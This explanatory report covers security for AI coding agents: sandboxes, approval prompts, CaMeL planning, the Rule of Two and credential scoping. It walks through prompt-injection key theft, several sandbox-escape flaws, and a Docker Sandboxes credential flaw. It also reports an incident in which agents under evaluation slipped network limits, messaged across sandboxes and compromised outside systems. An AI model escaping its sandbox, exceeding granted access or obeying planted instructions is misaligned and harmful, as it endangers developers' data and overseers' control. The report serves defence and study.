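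A monitor works only if every route to a protected resource passes through it, because an attacker needs just one route that doesn't. The policy should permit only what the task requires. The agent also must not be able to change the monitor or the policy. Amp's agent could change its policy by editing its own list of approved commands.

Claude Code's managed settings partly meet this last condition. An administrator can use them to turn on the sandbox for every developer, and Claude Code then ignores any local setting that would turn it off. But according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, administrators can't stop developers from adding to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. A hijacked agent that could edit a developer's settings could presumably add to the list too.

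A written policy has some advantages over a well-trained model. People can read it to find out why the monitor blocked an action, and they can check it against a specification. If the monitor works correctly, removing a permission never allows something that the old policy blocked. Retraining a model to resist a new attack, however, may make it worse at resisting an old one.

Writing the policy is the difficult part. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but a coding agent gets a different task every time. A model could write a policy for each task, but the policy would be only as reliable as the model. The monitor may also lack the information to apply a sensible policy. For example, an operating system can tell that a program is sending encrypted data to GitHub, but not whether the data is a bug fix or a private repository.

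### Which step of a theft a sandbox stops

Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and every program they start. By default, these commands and programs can write only inside the project folder and can't contact a domain until the developer approves it. But they can read almost the whole computer, including the folders that usually hold SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials, unless the developer blocks those folders.

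Suppose that a planted instruction tells the agent to steal a cloud key:

1. The agent reads the instruction. The sandbox has no effect on this step.
2. A shell command opens the key file. The default settings allow this, but a rule against reading the home directory would stop it.
3. The command tries to send the key to the attacker's server. A proxy, a program outside the sandbox that handles all its network traffic, holds the connection until the developer approves the domain.
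4. The agent tries again by putting the key in a public comment on the code host. If the developer has already approved that domain, the proxy lets the key through.

The sandbox is most useful at the third step. PromptArmor, the firm behind the Antigravity demonstration, also considers limits on outgoing traffic one of the most important controls, but warns that data can leave through domains people commonly allow. Anthropic names GitHub as an example in its documentation. The sandbox's proxy checks only the hostname and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't distinguish a push to the developer's repository from a push to the attacker's. Companies can install their own proxy to inspect the contents. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a separate proxy for git holds the real GitHub token and allows pushes only to the session's branch.

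Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out an SSH key, and one with unrestricted file access could change files outside the sandbox, escape and regain network access. The post's claim that a successful prompt injection is "fully isolated" is too strong, because with the default settings and GitHub on the approved list, the sandbox permits every step needed to leak a key through GitHub.

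The sandbox also doesn't cover Claude Code's own file-reading and web tools or MCP servers, which follow permission rules instead. It isn't available on native Windows. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, but an administrator can make Claude Code refuse to start instead.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how agents can get around network restrictions through a single permitted address. OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes during internal evaluations, with some of the models' safeguards turned off. The agents had no direct internet access but could download software packages through a shared service. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that they found the service would make other internet requests for them, and that they also used it to exchange messages between sandboxes. They went on to compromise systems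 at Hugging Face and gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, with no outside attacker directing them.

The paper argues that this sandbox failed because it was incomplete, not because sandboxes will fail against sufficiently capable agents. The package service gave the agents a route that nobody was checking. This explanation is fair but only partly reassuring, because coding agents nearly always need to install packages, and the paper acknowledges that large, general-purpose services are difficult to secure.

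### Files that programs outside the sandbox trust

An agent may not need to break out of its sandbox if it can write a file that another program will run. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven flaws that Pillar Security found in four coding tools. Four of the seven flaws arose this way.

| Root cause | Flaws | Tools affected |
|---|---|---|
| A program outside the sandbox trusted a file that the agent had written | 4 | Cursor (3), Antigravity (1) |
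| The harness approved a command by name without checking what its options did | 1 | Codex |
| A powerful background service accepted requests from inside the sandbox | 1 | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI |
| The sandbox allowed everything except a list of forbidden operations | 1 | Antigravity |

One of the Cursor flaws involved Python projects, which often include their own copy of the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. The sandbox let the agent change this copy because it was inside the project. Cursor's Python extension, which ran outside the sandbox, started the interpreter to find out what was installed. A hijacked agent could therefore replace the interpreter with the attacker's program without breaking the sandbox's rules, and the extension would run that program with the developer's full access.

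Blocking particular files is unreliable. Cursor's sandbox had rules to protect git's settings, which can name programs for git to run, but the rules depended on where the files were. Git lets a project keep its settings in a folder with a different name, so the agent could put them where the rules didn't apply.

The background service in the table is Docker, which many developers use to run software in isolated containers. Docker has broad access to the machine, so an agent that can send it requests can use it to do things the sandbox prevents the agent from doing directly. The shared package service played a similar role in the OpenAI incident.

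Cohen and colleagues recommend that harnesses ask for approval before an agent changes a file that can start a program. They also recommend running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent, recording whether each file came from the user, the repository or the agent, and blocking access to background services that the task doesn't need. These measures are sensible but would interrupt some ordinary work, since developers ask agents to edit files such as build scripts and test settings.

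Cursor fixed the three flaws specific to it. OpenAI fixed the Codex command flaw and paid a reward for a high-severity bug, and Pillar lists the Docker flaw as fixed too. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch the two Antigravity flaws. Google considered them hard to exploit because the developer would first have to trust a malicious repository or be tricked in some other way. That requirement does make an attack harder, but as with Claude Code's trust dialog, the developer may not know what they are accepting.

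Pillar sells a product that monitors these handoffs between programs, so it has an interest in presenting them as a serious gap. The vendors' fixes support its technical findings. But Pillar goes too far in concluding that an agent was "never sandboxed" if it can write the future inputs of other systems. By that definition, nobody could sandbox a coding agent, because its job is to write code that someone will run. A sandbox can still limit what the agent does during the session, but it doesn't restrict the new code once the developer runs that code in their own terminal.

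### Approval prompts and standing rules

Harnesses often rely on the developer to approve actions that a fixed rule can't decide. This only helps if developers read the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Careful users would also approve most prompts when most commands are safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

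Anthropic also ran a controlled study, which is better evidence. It recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Human review would have added little to the classifier, because the testers caught only six commands that it missed.

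The testers worked in an artificial environment, with none of their own code or credentials at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also making a case for auto mode. But the artificial setting doesn't explain as easily why the testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop suggests that each prompt makes people less likely to read the next one carefully.

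Developers can avoid repeated approval prompts by creating a standing rule that approves matching commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had manually created such a rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can start any other program.

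Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. About 48% of all active users have effectively approved every command in the first case, and about 24% in the second. Developers also start 25% of interactive sessions in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

Standing rules also match the text of a command, which may not reveal its effects. Claude Code once allowed ping, a network-testing program, to run without approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a planted instruction could make the agent read an API key and include it in the address given to ping. Looking up that address would send the key to the attacker's server. The Codex flaw that Pillar found was similar, because the harness trusted a git command that normally only displays information but could do more with certain options.

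Untrusted text can affect permission rules. *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that text in a repository can influence which permissions an agent requests. A saved rule can also contain a secret, as in the leaked Claude Code settings files.

Auto mode ignores the broadest standing rules while it is active, so commands that match them still go to the classifier. A sandbox can reduce permission prompts, because commands that stay within its limits don't need approval. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced prompts by 84%. Developers may then review the remaining requests more carefully, although Anthropic didn't test whether they catch more dangerous ones. Users do seem more willing to reject a plan for the whole task than a single action. They turn down 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though many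 of those rejections may be unrelated to safety.

### Planning before reading untrusted text

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes the agent decide what to do before it reads anything that an attacker could have written. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts, which work together as follows:

1. A planning model receives the user's request, but no web pages, files or tool results. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
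2. An interpreter, an ordinary program, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model can return a value, such as a date or a name, but can't call tools or send instructions to the planner.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to each value that record where it came from and who may read it.
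5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies it.

This gives the agent control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) defines as confining the agent's execution to a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text may influence which planned branch the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. For example, a bug report can't make the agent read a private repository if the plan doesn't include reading one.

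The guarantee doesn't cover the values that pass through the plan. If a plan includes sending a file to an address found in an email, an attacker who writes the email can supply the address. CaMeL relies on its labels and policies to catch this, and a company that uses CaMeL has to decide what those policies are. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* ran its experiments without any policies, partly because the choice would have been arbitrary and would have affected the results.

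The labels are also difficult to use once a model has combined several sources. Since nobody can read from the model which input caused which output, the safe assumption is that every input affected the result. If *L*(*x*) is the set of labels on a value *x*, and a model produces *y* from the inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*</sub>, then

*L*(*y*) = *L*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) ∪ *L*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub>)

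After a few steps, almost every value can carry almost every label. A strict policy will then block nearly everything, because any output might contain private data or reflect a stranger's instruction. The usual solution is to allow specific exceptions, such as publishing one piece of private data or treating one untrusted document as reliable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls choosing these exceptions safely a longstanding challenge. It also warns that proof of who wrote something doesn't establish that it is safe.

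### The cost in completed tasks

Planning in advance is easier when the agent can predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) compares CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use well-defined tools such as a calendar, with plans for operating a desktop computer through its screen. The AgentDojo plans averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while the desktop plans averaged 41.1 and 39.7 because the planner had to prepare for situations it couldn't see, such as an unexpected pop-up.

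On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this version of CaMeL retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen as they worked. The researchers had turned off the policies that restrict data, which might have blocked more tasks if left on. Some smaller open models, however, improved by up to 19%, perhaps because writing a complete plan helped them organise the task.

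An attacker could still affect these agents by misleading the model that looked at the screen. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan already included a step to close such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among actions the planner has already approved.

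OSWorld doesn't measure how much a coding agent would lose. Coding agents use text tools, which are easier to describe in a plan than clicks on a screen, but their next step often depends on an unpredictable error message. Foerster and colleagues identify tasks whose steps are specified in untrusted data as a basic limitation of CaMeL and similar systems, and many bug reports specify steps in this way.

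According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), CaMeL's programming language also limits the agent by not letting it define its own functions in a plan. The paper proposes an alternative called TACIT, in which the agent writes programs in Scala and a compiler checks what they can access before they run. Code that processes a secret can't print it, save it to a file or send it over the network, and the agent never receives the secret in readable form. TACIT allows more complex programs than CaMeL, but a coding agent would still have to work through these programs instead of the ordinary shell commands that most development tools expect.

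### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler way to limit an agent. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it. Meta based the rule partly on Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property covers making changes as well as outgoing communication, so the rule can also apply to sabotage.

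The rule allows an agent to change its configuration during a session. For example, it can research a problem on the web without access to private data, then switch permanently to internal systems with outside communication disabled. Text it has already read stays in its prompt, so an earlier injection could still influence the agent, but it would have no way to send private data out.

One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change production systems without asking a person each time. It has properties B and C, so Meta restricts A by filtering everything the agent reads by who wrote it. This wouldn't help if an attacker took over an employee's account or hid instructions in a file that an employee copied from the web. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a user may approve a request without reading it.

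The rule is easy to remember, but its categories are open to interpretation. An agent that reads issues filed by strangers and can write to a public repository has properties A and C. Whether it also has B depends on whether the repository counts as a sensitive system, which it probably should if thousands of people install software from it.

### Fixing an issue under these limits

Each design would change how an agent handles the request to fix an issue and open a pull request:

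| Design | What the agent does | What the developer loses | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| File and network sandbox | Reads only the project and contacts only the code host and package registry | Web searches, and tests that need other files or services | Leak data through the code host, or put a flaw in the fix |
| Rule of Two without A | Reads only text and code from trusted people | Automatic fixes for bugs that strangers report | Use a trusted person's account |
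| Rule of Two without B | Works on a public copy with no private data or rights over the original | Private packages and tests against internal systems | Propose a flawed fix |
| Rule of Two without C | Prepares a fix for the developer to review and publish | Unattended work | Get a flaw past the developer |
| CaMeL | Follows a plan written before it reads the issue | The freedom to choose its next step from what it finds | Influence the contents of the fix |

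A CaMeL plan for this task might fetch the issue, have the quarantined model suggest a change, run the project's tests and open a pull request in the same repository. This would have prevented the 2025 attack on GitHub's MCP server, because the plan wouldn't have included reading private repositories. It could also help against forged comments if the interpreter took each author's name directly from GitHub's data instead of using a model to extract it from the text.

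If the tests failed for an unexpected reason, a normal agent would read the error, search the code and try something else. CaMeL's planner can't read the error, because untrusted code may have produced it, so the plan can handle only failures that the planner anticipated. A related system called Fides is more flexible because it plans one action at a time, but it also hides tool results from the planner.

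A fix written by a model that has read a stranger's issue is labeled untrusted, even if it passes the tests. A policy that keeps untrusted data out of pull requests would therefore block every fix based on an outside bug report, while an exception may let an attacker influence the code. The tests also run this code, so the agent needs a sandbox as well as a plan.

For most projects, the most practical arrangement is probably to run the agent in a sandbox that contains only the relevant repository, then have a developer review the fix and open the pull request outside the sandbox. The agent can still investigate errors, and the developer reviews one finished change instead of approving dozens of individual commands. The developer still has to read the code carefully, including any changes to build scripts and settings files, before running it on a machine that holds their credentials.

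## Limiting what the agent's credentials can do

Even an agent in a sandbox usually needs a credential for its model provider, and often another to fetch private code or publish its work. Developers can limit the damage from a hijacked agent by deciding in advance what each credential permits, how long it stays valid, whose identity it uses and whether the agent holds a copy.

### What developers use now

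The MCP server figures quoted earlier from Ganesan's paper come from Astrix, a company that sells credential management. According to *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), Astrix collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and had a language model read the README file of each one. About 30% didn't contain a real server, so the study covers roughly 3,600 servers.

The model classified 88% of servers as needing credentials. Fixed API keys or access tokens accounted for 53% and OAuth for 8.5%, and the model couldn't identify the type for another 26.4%. These shares add up to 88%, so they seem to be percentages of all servers, not just those that need credentials. Among servers whose credential type was identified, about 86% used fixed credentials. Skverer warns that the model may have misjudged which servers need credentials, and that a README shows only the setup its author describes.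 The data is also more than a year old.

OAuth's share is low partly because some services don't support it. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that an MCP server for such a service has to ask the user for a long-term API key.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) found 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. The 24,008 secrets it found in MCP configuration files equal less than 0.1% of that total, so they are a small part of a much older problem. Agents may also add to the problem in other ways. GitGuardian (2026) reports in its press release that about 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, twice the rate for GitHub as a whole. The company attributes this partly to inexperienced developers who ignore warnings or tell the tool to include a secret.

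The table lists the measures roughly from weakest to strongest protection against theft. This order doesn't hold for protection against misuse through the agent.

| Measure | If an attacker tries to steal the credential | If an attacker misuses it through the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Limits what a stolen copy can do | Sets the same limit |
| Short life | Limits how long a copy works | Has little effect during the session |
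| Separate identity for the agent | Makes misuse easier to notice and stop | Does the same, and allows narrower permissions than the developer's |
| Proxy that adds the credential outside the sandbox | Prevents copying, if the proxy sends the credential only to the right places | Has no effect unless the proxy also checks what each request does |
| Key bound to hardware and destination | Prevents copying and use at another service | Has no effect within the services the agent may use |

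### Scope and lifetime

A developer can limit a GitHub token to selected repositories and to particular actions, such as reading code or opening pull requests. GitHub then rejects any request outside those limits, even if a thief has stolen the token or planted text has hijacked the agent.

An experiment with decoy keys suggests that restricting a key's permissions also makes it less useful to a thief. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes how Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 software images (packaged copies of programs) containing keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic. Bots used up the entire balance of the unrestricted OpenAI and Anthropic keys. Some keys in the second round had restricted permissions, and none of those received a request that would have consumed tokens.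 However, these bots were looking for easy profit, and someone targeting a particular company might still find a use for a restricted key.

Attackers can use a short-lived credential before it expires. In the first round of the same experiment, bots used more than half of the Amazon keys within a minute of publication and all of them within 15 minutes. The fastest took 7.86 seconds. A token with a one-hour lifetime would still have been valid each time.

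But most bots began by asking Amazon whose key they had found, and about half of the addresses stopped there. The OpenAI keys were used in small bursts, then not at all for several weeks. About a month after the last image was posted, someone sent 143 requests with one key in under 24 hours and emptied the account. The researchers suspect that thieves had tested the keys and resold them. A key that expired after an hour would have been useless to a buyer, so short lifetimes help mainly against delayed misuse.

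Few organisations replace credentials anywhere near that quickly. Of the valid secrets that GitGuardian detected in public repositories in 2022, 64% still worked four years later. GitGuardian says teams fear breaking production systems if they replace a credential, which is a good argument for tokens that expire and renew automatically. But if the agent can also read the longer-lived credential used to renew the token, a thief can copy that instead.

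### A separate identity for the agent

When an agent uses the developer's account, a service can't distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's. An agent with its own account can start with no permissions and receive only those it needs. A security team can also search the service's logs for the agent's actions and disable the agent's account without locking out the developer.

An OAuth extension called token exchange lets a token name both the person on whose behalf a program acts and the program itself. A service can then permit only what both are allowed to do:

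*A*<sub>permitted</sub> = *A*<sub>developer</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>agent</sub>

where each *A* is a set of allowed actions. Tymshare's compiler effectively worked with the union of its two authorities instead. With the intersection, the Azure DevOps attack described earlier would have failed if the agent had no rights in the project whose wiki it read, even though the reviewer did.

This depends on the agent having no way to use the developer's own credentials, so it shouldn't run under the developer's operating-system account.

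Ganesan reports that Microsoft and other companies already sell systems that register agents and assign a responsible person to each, and that NIST, the US standards institute, has begun a project on agent identity. He argues that none of the products he knows of also binds the agent's key to secure hardware and to a person's signed permission.

### Publishing packages without a stored token

Trusted publishing gives an identity to a release workflow instead of to a person or an agent. It works as follows:

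1. A maintainer tells the package registry which repository and workflow file may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, the code host gives the job a signed statement that identifies the repository and workflow.
3. The registry verifies the statement and issues a short-lived token for the upload.

The maintainer no longer needs a long-lived publishing token, which an attacker could steal from a laptop or the maintainer could overlook when revoking old credentials, as Cline did before its unauthorised release.

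Trusted publishing doesn't prevent misuse by code that runs inside the trusted workflow. If Cline's nightly job had used it but still restored files from the shared cache, an attacker could have published during the job without stealing a long-lived credential. Build machines are also common targets. According to GitGuardian, 59% of the machines compromised in the second wave of Shai-Hulud were build runners, not personal computers.

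### How a credential proxy works

A credential proxy lets an agent use a key without receiving a copy. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how this works in Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each coding agent in its own small virtual machine:

1. The developer stores the key on their own computer, normally in the operating system's keychain.
2. The agent receives a placeholder, such as the words "proxy-managed", where the key would normally be.
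3. The agent sends a request with the placeholder.
4. A proxy outside the virtual machine intercepts the request and checks whether its destination belongs to a service that should receive the key.
5. If so, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

A planted instruction to print every environment variable, or to search the virtual machine for keys, would therefore find only the placeholder.

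The proxy hides a credential but doesn't limit what it can be used for. For GitHub, Docker suggests supplying the token that the developer's GitHub command-line program already uses, which may cover every repository they can reach. The proxy adds this token to requests for several GitHub addresses, including a site for publishing short pieces of text and code. A hijacked agent could read a private repository and publish its contents on that site, if the token permits both.

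SSH keys have the same limitation. Docker Sandboxes forwards signature requests to a program that holds the private key on the developer's computer, so the agent can use the key while the sandbox is running, subject to the sandbox's network rules.

Some settings weaken the protection against theft too. An agent configuration can specify that the real OAuth token enters the sandbox. Docker also has an experimental option for credentials that don't fit the usual pattern, in which the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real secret wherever it appears in a request to an approved host. If that host stores text, an agent could write the placeholder into a comment, and the proxy might publish the secret. Docker recommends the standard method wherever it works.

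A proxy that examines each request can limit misuse of a credential as well as theft. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, lets developers write a short program that can log, change or cancel any request to a chosen host. Such a program could add a GitHub token only to requests about one repository. But the developer has to know which requests are safe, as with any other written policy.

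### The flaw in Docker Sandboxes

A proxy also has to decide correctly where it may send a credential. On 30 November 2026, Docker fixed a flaw in this decision (CVE-2026-136998) that Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs had found.

Docker Sandboxes reads its credential settings from a kit, a packaged agent configuration that developers can download from a third party. The kit lists the services it needs and the addresses that should receive each key. When a developer approves a third-party kit's request, Docker Sandboxes records the service and the approved addresses.

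The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026) explains that the software never read the recorded addresses again. It checked only that the developer had approved some use of the service, then sent the key wherever the current version of the kit specified. An attack would take these steps:

1. The attacker publishes a useful kit that sends the developer's Anthropic key only to Anthropic.
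2. The developer approves this once.
3. The attacker releases an update that names a different server.
4. The next time the developer creates a sandbox with the kit, the proxy sends the real key to that server without asking again.

Kennedy demonstrated this with a dummy key and a test server on his own machine. The log recorded an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key to it. The update could also add the attacker's server to the sandbox's list of permitted addresses, so the network limits wouldn't have stopped the theft. Deleting the sandbox didn't cancel the approval.

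The kit gives its instructions to the proxy, so this attack doesn't require the model to follow any planted text. The proxy was itself a confused deputy, since it held the real key and let a less trusted party choose where to send that key. As with Plugin4Shell, the attacker also exploited the difference between the version someone had approved and the version that ran later.

Version 0.43.0, released on 15 September, introduced the flaw along with the approval system. Thirteen integrations, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, shared the affected code, although Kennedy tested only Anthropic's. Keys are also available to every sandbox by default, so one bad kit could expose a key that other projects relied on.

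Kennedy rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the CVSS severity scale. On version 4.0, he rated it 6.9 and Docker rated it 5.6, because they disagreed on whether to count harm to the account behind a stolen key. Counting it seems reasonable, because the proxy exists to protect that account. The Hacker News reports no known attacks.

According to PCQuest, version 0.55.0 sends API keys and OAuth credentials only to approved destinations. But Docker documents an older kit format that receives its declared credentials without such approval, so developers have reason to check which format a kit uses.

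One safeguard against such mistakes is to keep the list of allowed destinations where neither the agent nor its configuration can change it. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, describes an organisation-wide list that overrides the settings of individual sandboxes. Adding an address to a sandbox, or configuring a credential for that address, doesn't permit connections beyond that list. This would block a redirect to a server the attacker owns, but not a leak through GitHub, which is on LangChain's standard list.

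### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Ganesan, an independent researcher, proposed the Agent Authenticator in November 2026. The design is based on passkeys, which let people log in without a password. Each website has a separate passkey, normally kept in secure hardware. The browser sends the hardware the address of the site the user is visiting, so a fake login page can't obtain a signature that works on the real site.

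Passkeys need a person to confirm each login, so an unattended agent can't use them directly. Ganesan adapts them to address four kinds of failure that he found in past incidents:

| Failure | What goes wrong | The proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient bearer secrets | Any program on the machine can read a credential that works from anywhere | A separate key for each service, which never leaves secure hardware |
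| Controls inside the agent | Text that hijacks the agent can also disable its safeguards | A separate program that checks each request before signing it |
| Overly broad scope | A credential permits far more than the task needs, for far too long | A signed mandate that lists what the agent may do and when the permission ends |
| Missing attribution | A service can't tell the agent's actions from the developer's | Signed records that link each action to an agent and a person |

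A mandate is a statement of permission that the developer signs with their own passkey. It names the services and actions that the agent may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time. The system would work like this:

1. The authenticator, a program that runs outside the agent's control, creates a key for one service.
2. It shows the developer a draft mandate in plain language, and the developer signs it.
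3. When the agent needs the service, the harness opens the connection and reads the destination from it.
4. The authenticator checks the requested action against the mandate. For a high-risk action, it also asks the developer to approve that specific action, on their phone if necessary.
5. The authenticator signs the request along with the destination. The service checks the signature and issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

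The third step prevents the model from choosing the destination. A planted instruction can make the agent contact a fake service, but the agent has no key for that address, and the real service would reject a signature made for a different address. An ordinary program compares the addresses. In CredLeakBench, models that made this comparison themselves leaked less but still made mistakes.

If a mandate allows it, an agent can pass part of its authority to another agent, but can never add to it. For a parent mandate with services *S*, actions *A*, expiry time *T* and minimum hardware security level *L*, the new mandate must satisfy

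*S*′ ⊆ *S*, *A*′ ⊆ *A*, *T*′ ≤ *T* and *L*′ ≥ *L*

Ganesan has not built a full implementation, so there are no measurements of whether the system works or whether developers would tolerate it. Based on the incident reports and the design, he judges that it would have blocked the Shai-Hulud worm and contained the 2025 attack on GitHub's MCP server. His judgement about the GitHub attack assumes a mandate limited to named repositories. A developer who gets tired of adding repositories could sign a mandate that covers every repository, which would let the attack work again.

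Even with a narrow mandate, a hijacked agent could misuse any service or action the mandate allows. Most desktop operating systems also can't prove which program asked the hardware for a signature. The authenticator would accept requests only from programs it had launched, but it would enforce this in software, so an attacker with administrator rights could bypass the check.

Services would also have to accept the new signatures. For services that don't, the authenticator could obtain an ordinary token and keep it away from the model. This would protect the token about as well as a credential proxy does, but anyone who stole it could still use it.

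### Fixing an issue with a broad or narrow token

The earlier example compared a token that covered 40 repositories for 90 days with one that covered a single repository for an hour. Suppose the narrow token also permits only what the task needs, which is reading the code and issues, pushing a branch and opening a pull request. Suppose a stranger then hijacks the agent through an issue.

| What the attacker wants | With the broad token | With the narrow token |
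|---|---|---|
| Private code | Everything in 30 private repositories | Nothing, because the token covers one public repository |
| Changes to other projects | Harmful code in any of the other 39 repositories | Nothing |
| Changes to this project | Harmful code in the fix, or directly in the main branch if no rule protects it | The same |
| Access after the session | Up to 90 days with a stolen copy | At most the rest of the hour with a stolen copy |
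| Further credentials | Any key that someone left in the 40 repositories | Any key that someone left in this one, which was already public |

A proxy that keeps the token out of the agent's reach would remove even the remaining hour in which a stolen token could be used. Permission to push code usually covers both the main branch and new branches, so protecting the main branch requires either a separate project rule or a proxy that accepts pushes only to a new branch.

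A narrow token doesn't protect the repositories it excludes if the agent can reach them another way. A developer might create a token for one project, then start a Docker sandbox that also forwards signature requests to an SSH key valid for all 40 repositories. If the network rules permit SSH connections to GitHub, a hijacked agent can use the key instead of the token.

Someone also has to choose the token's scope before the agent reads the issue. If the fix needs a second repository, the agent will have to request more access, and the issue's author may have influenced that request. Granting it automatically would let an attacker widen the token's scope, so the developer should decide, preferably after checking why the fix needs the other repository.
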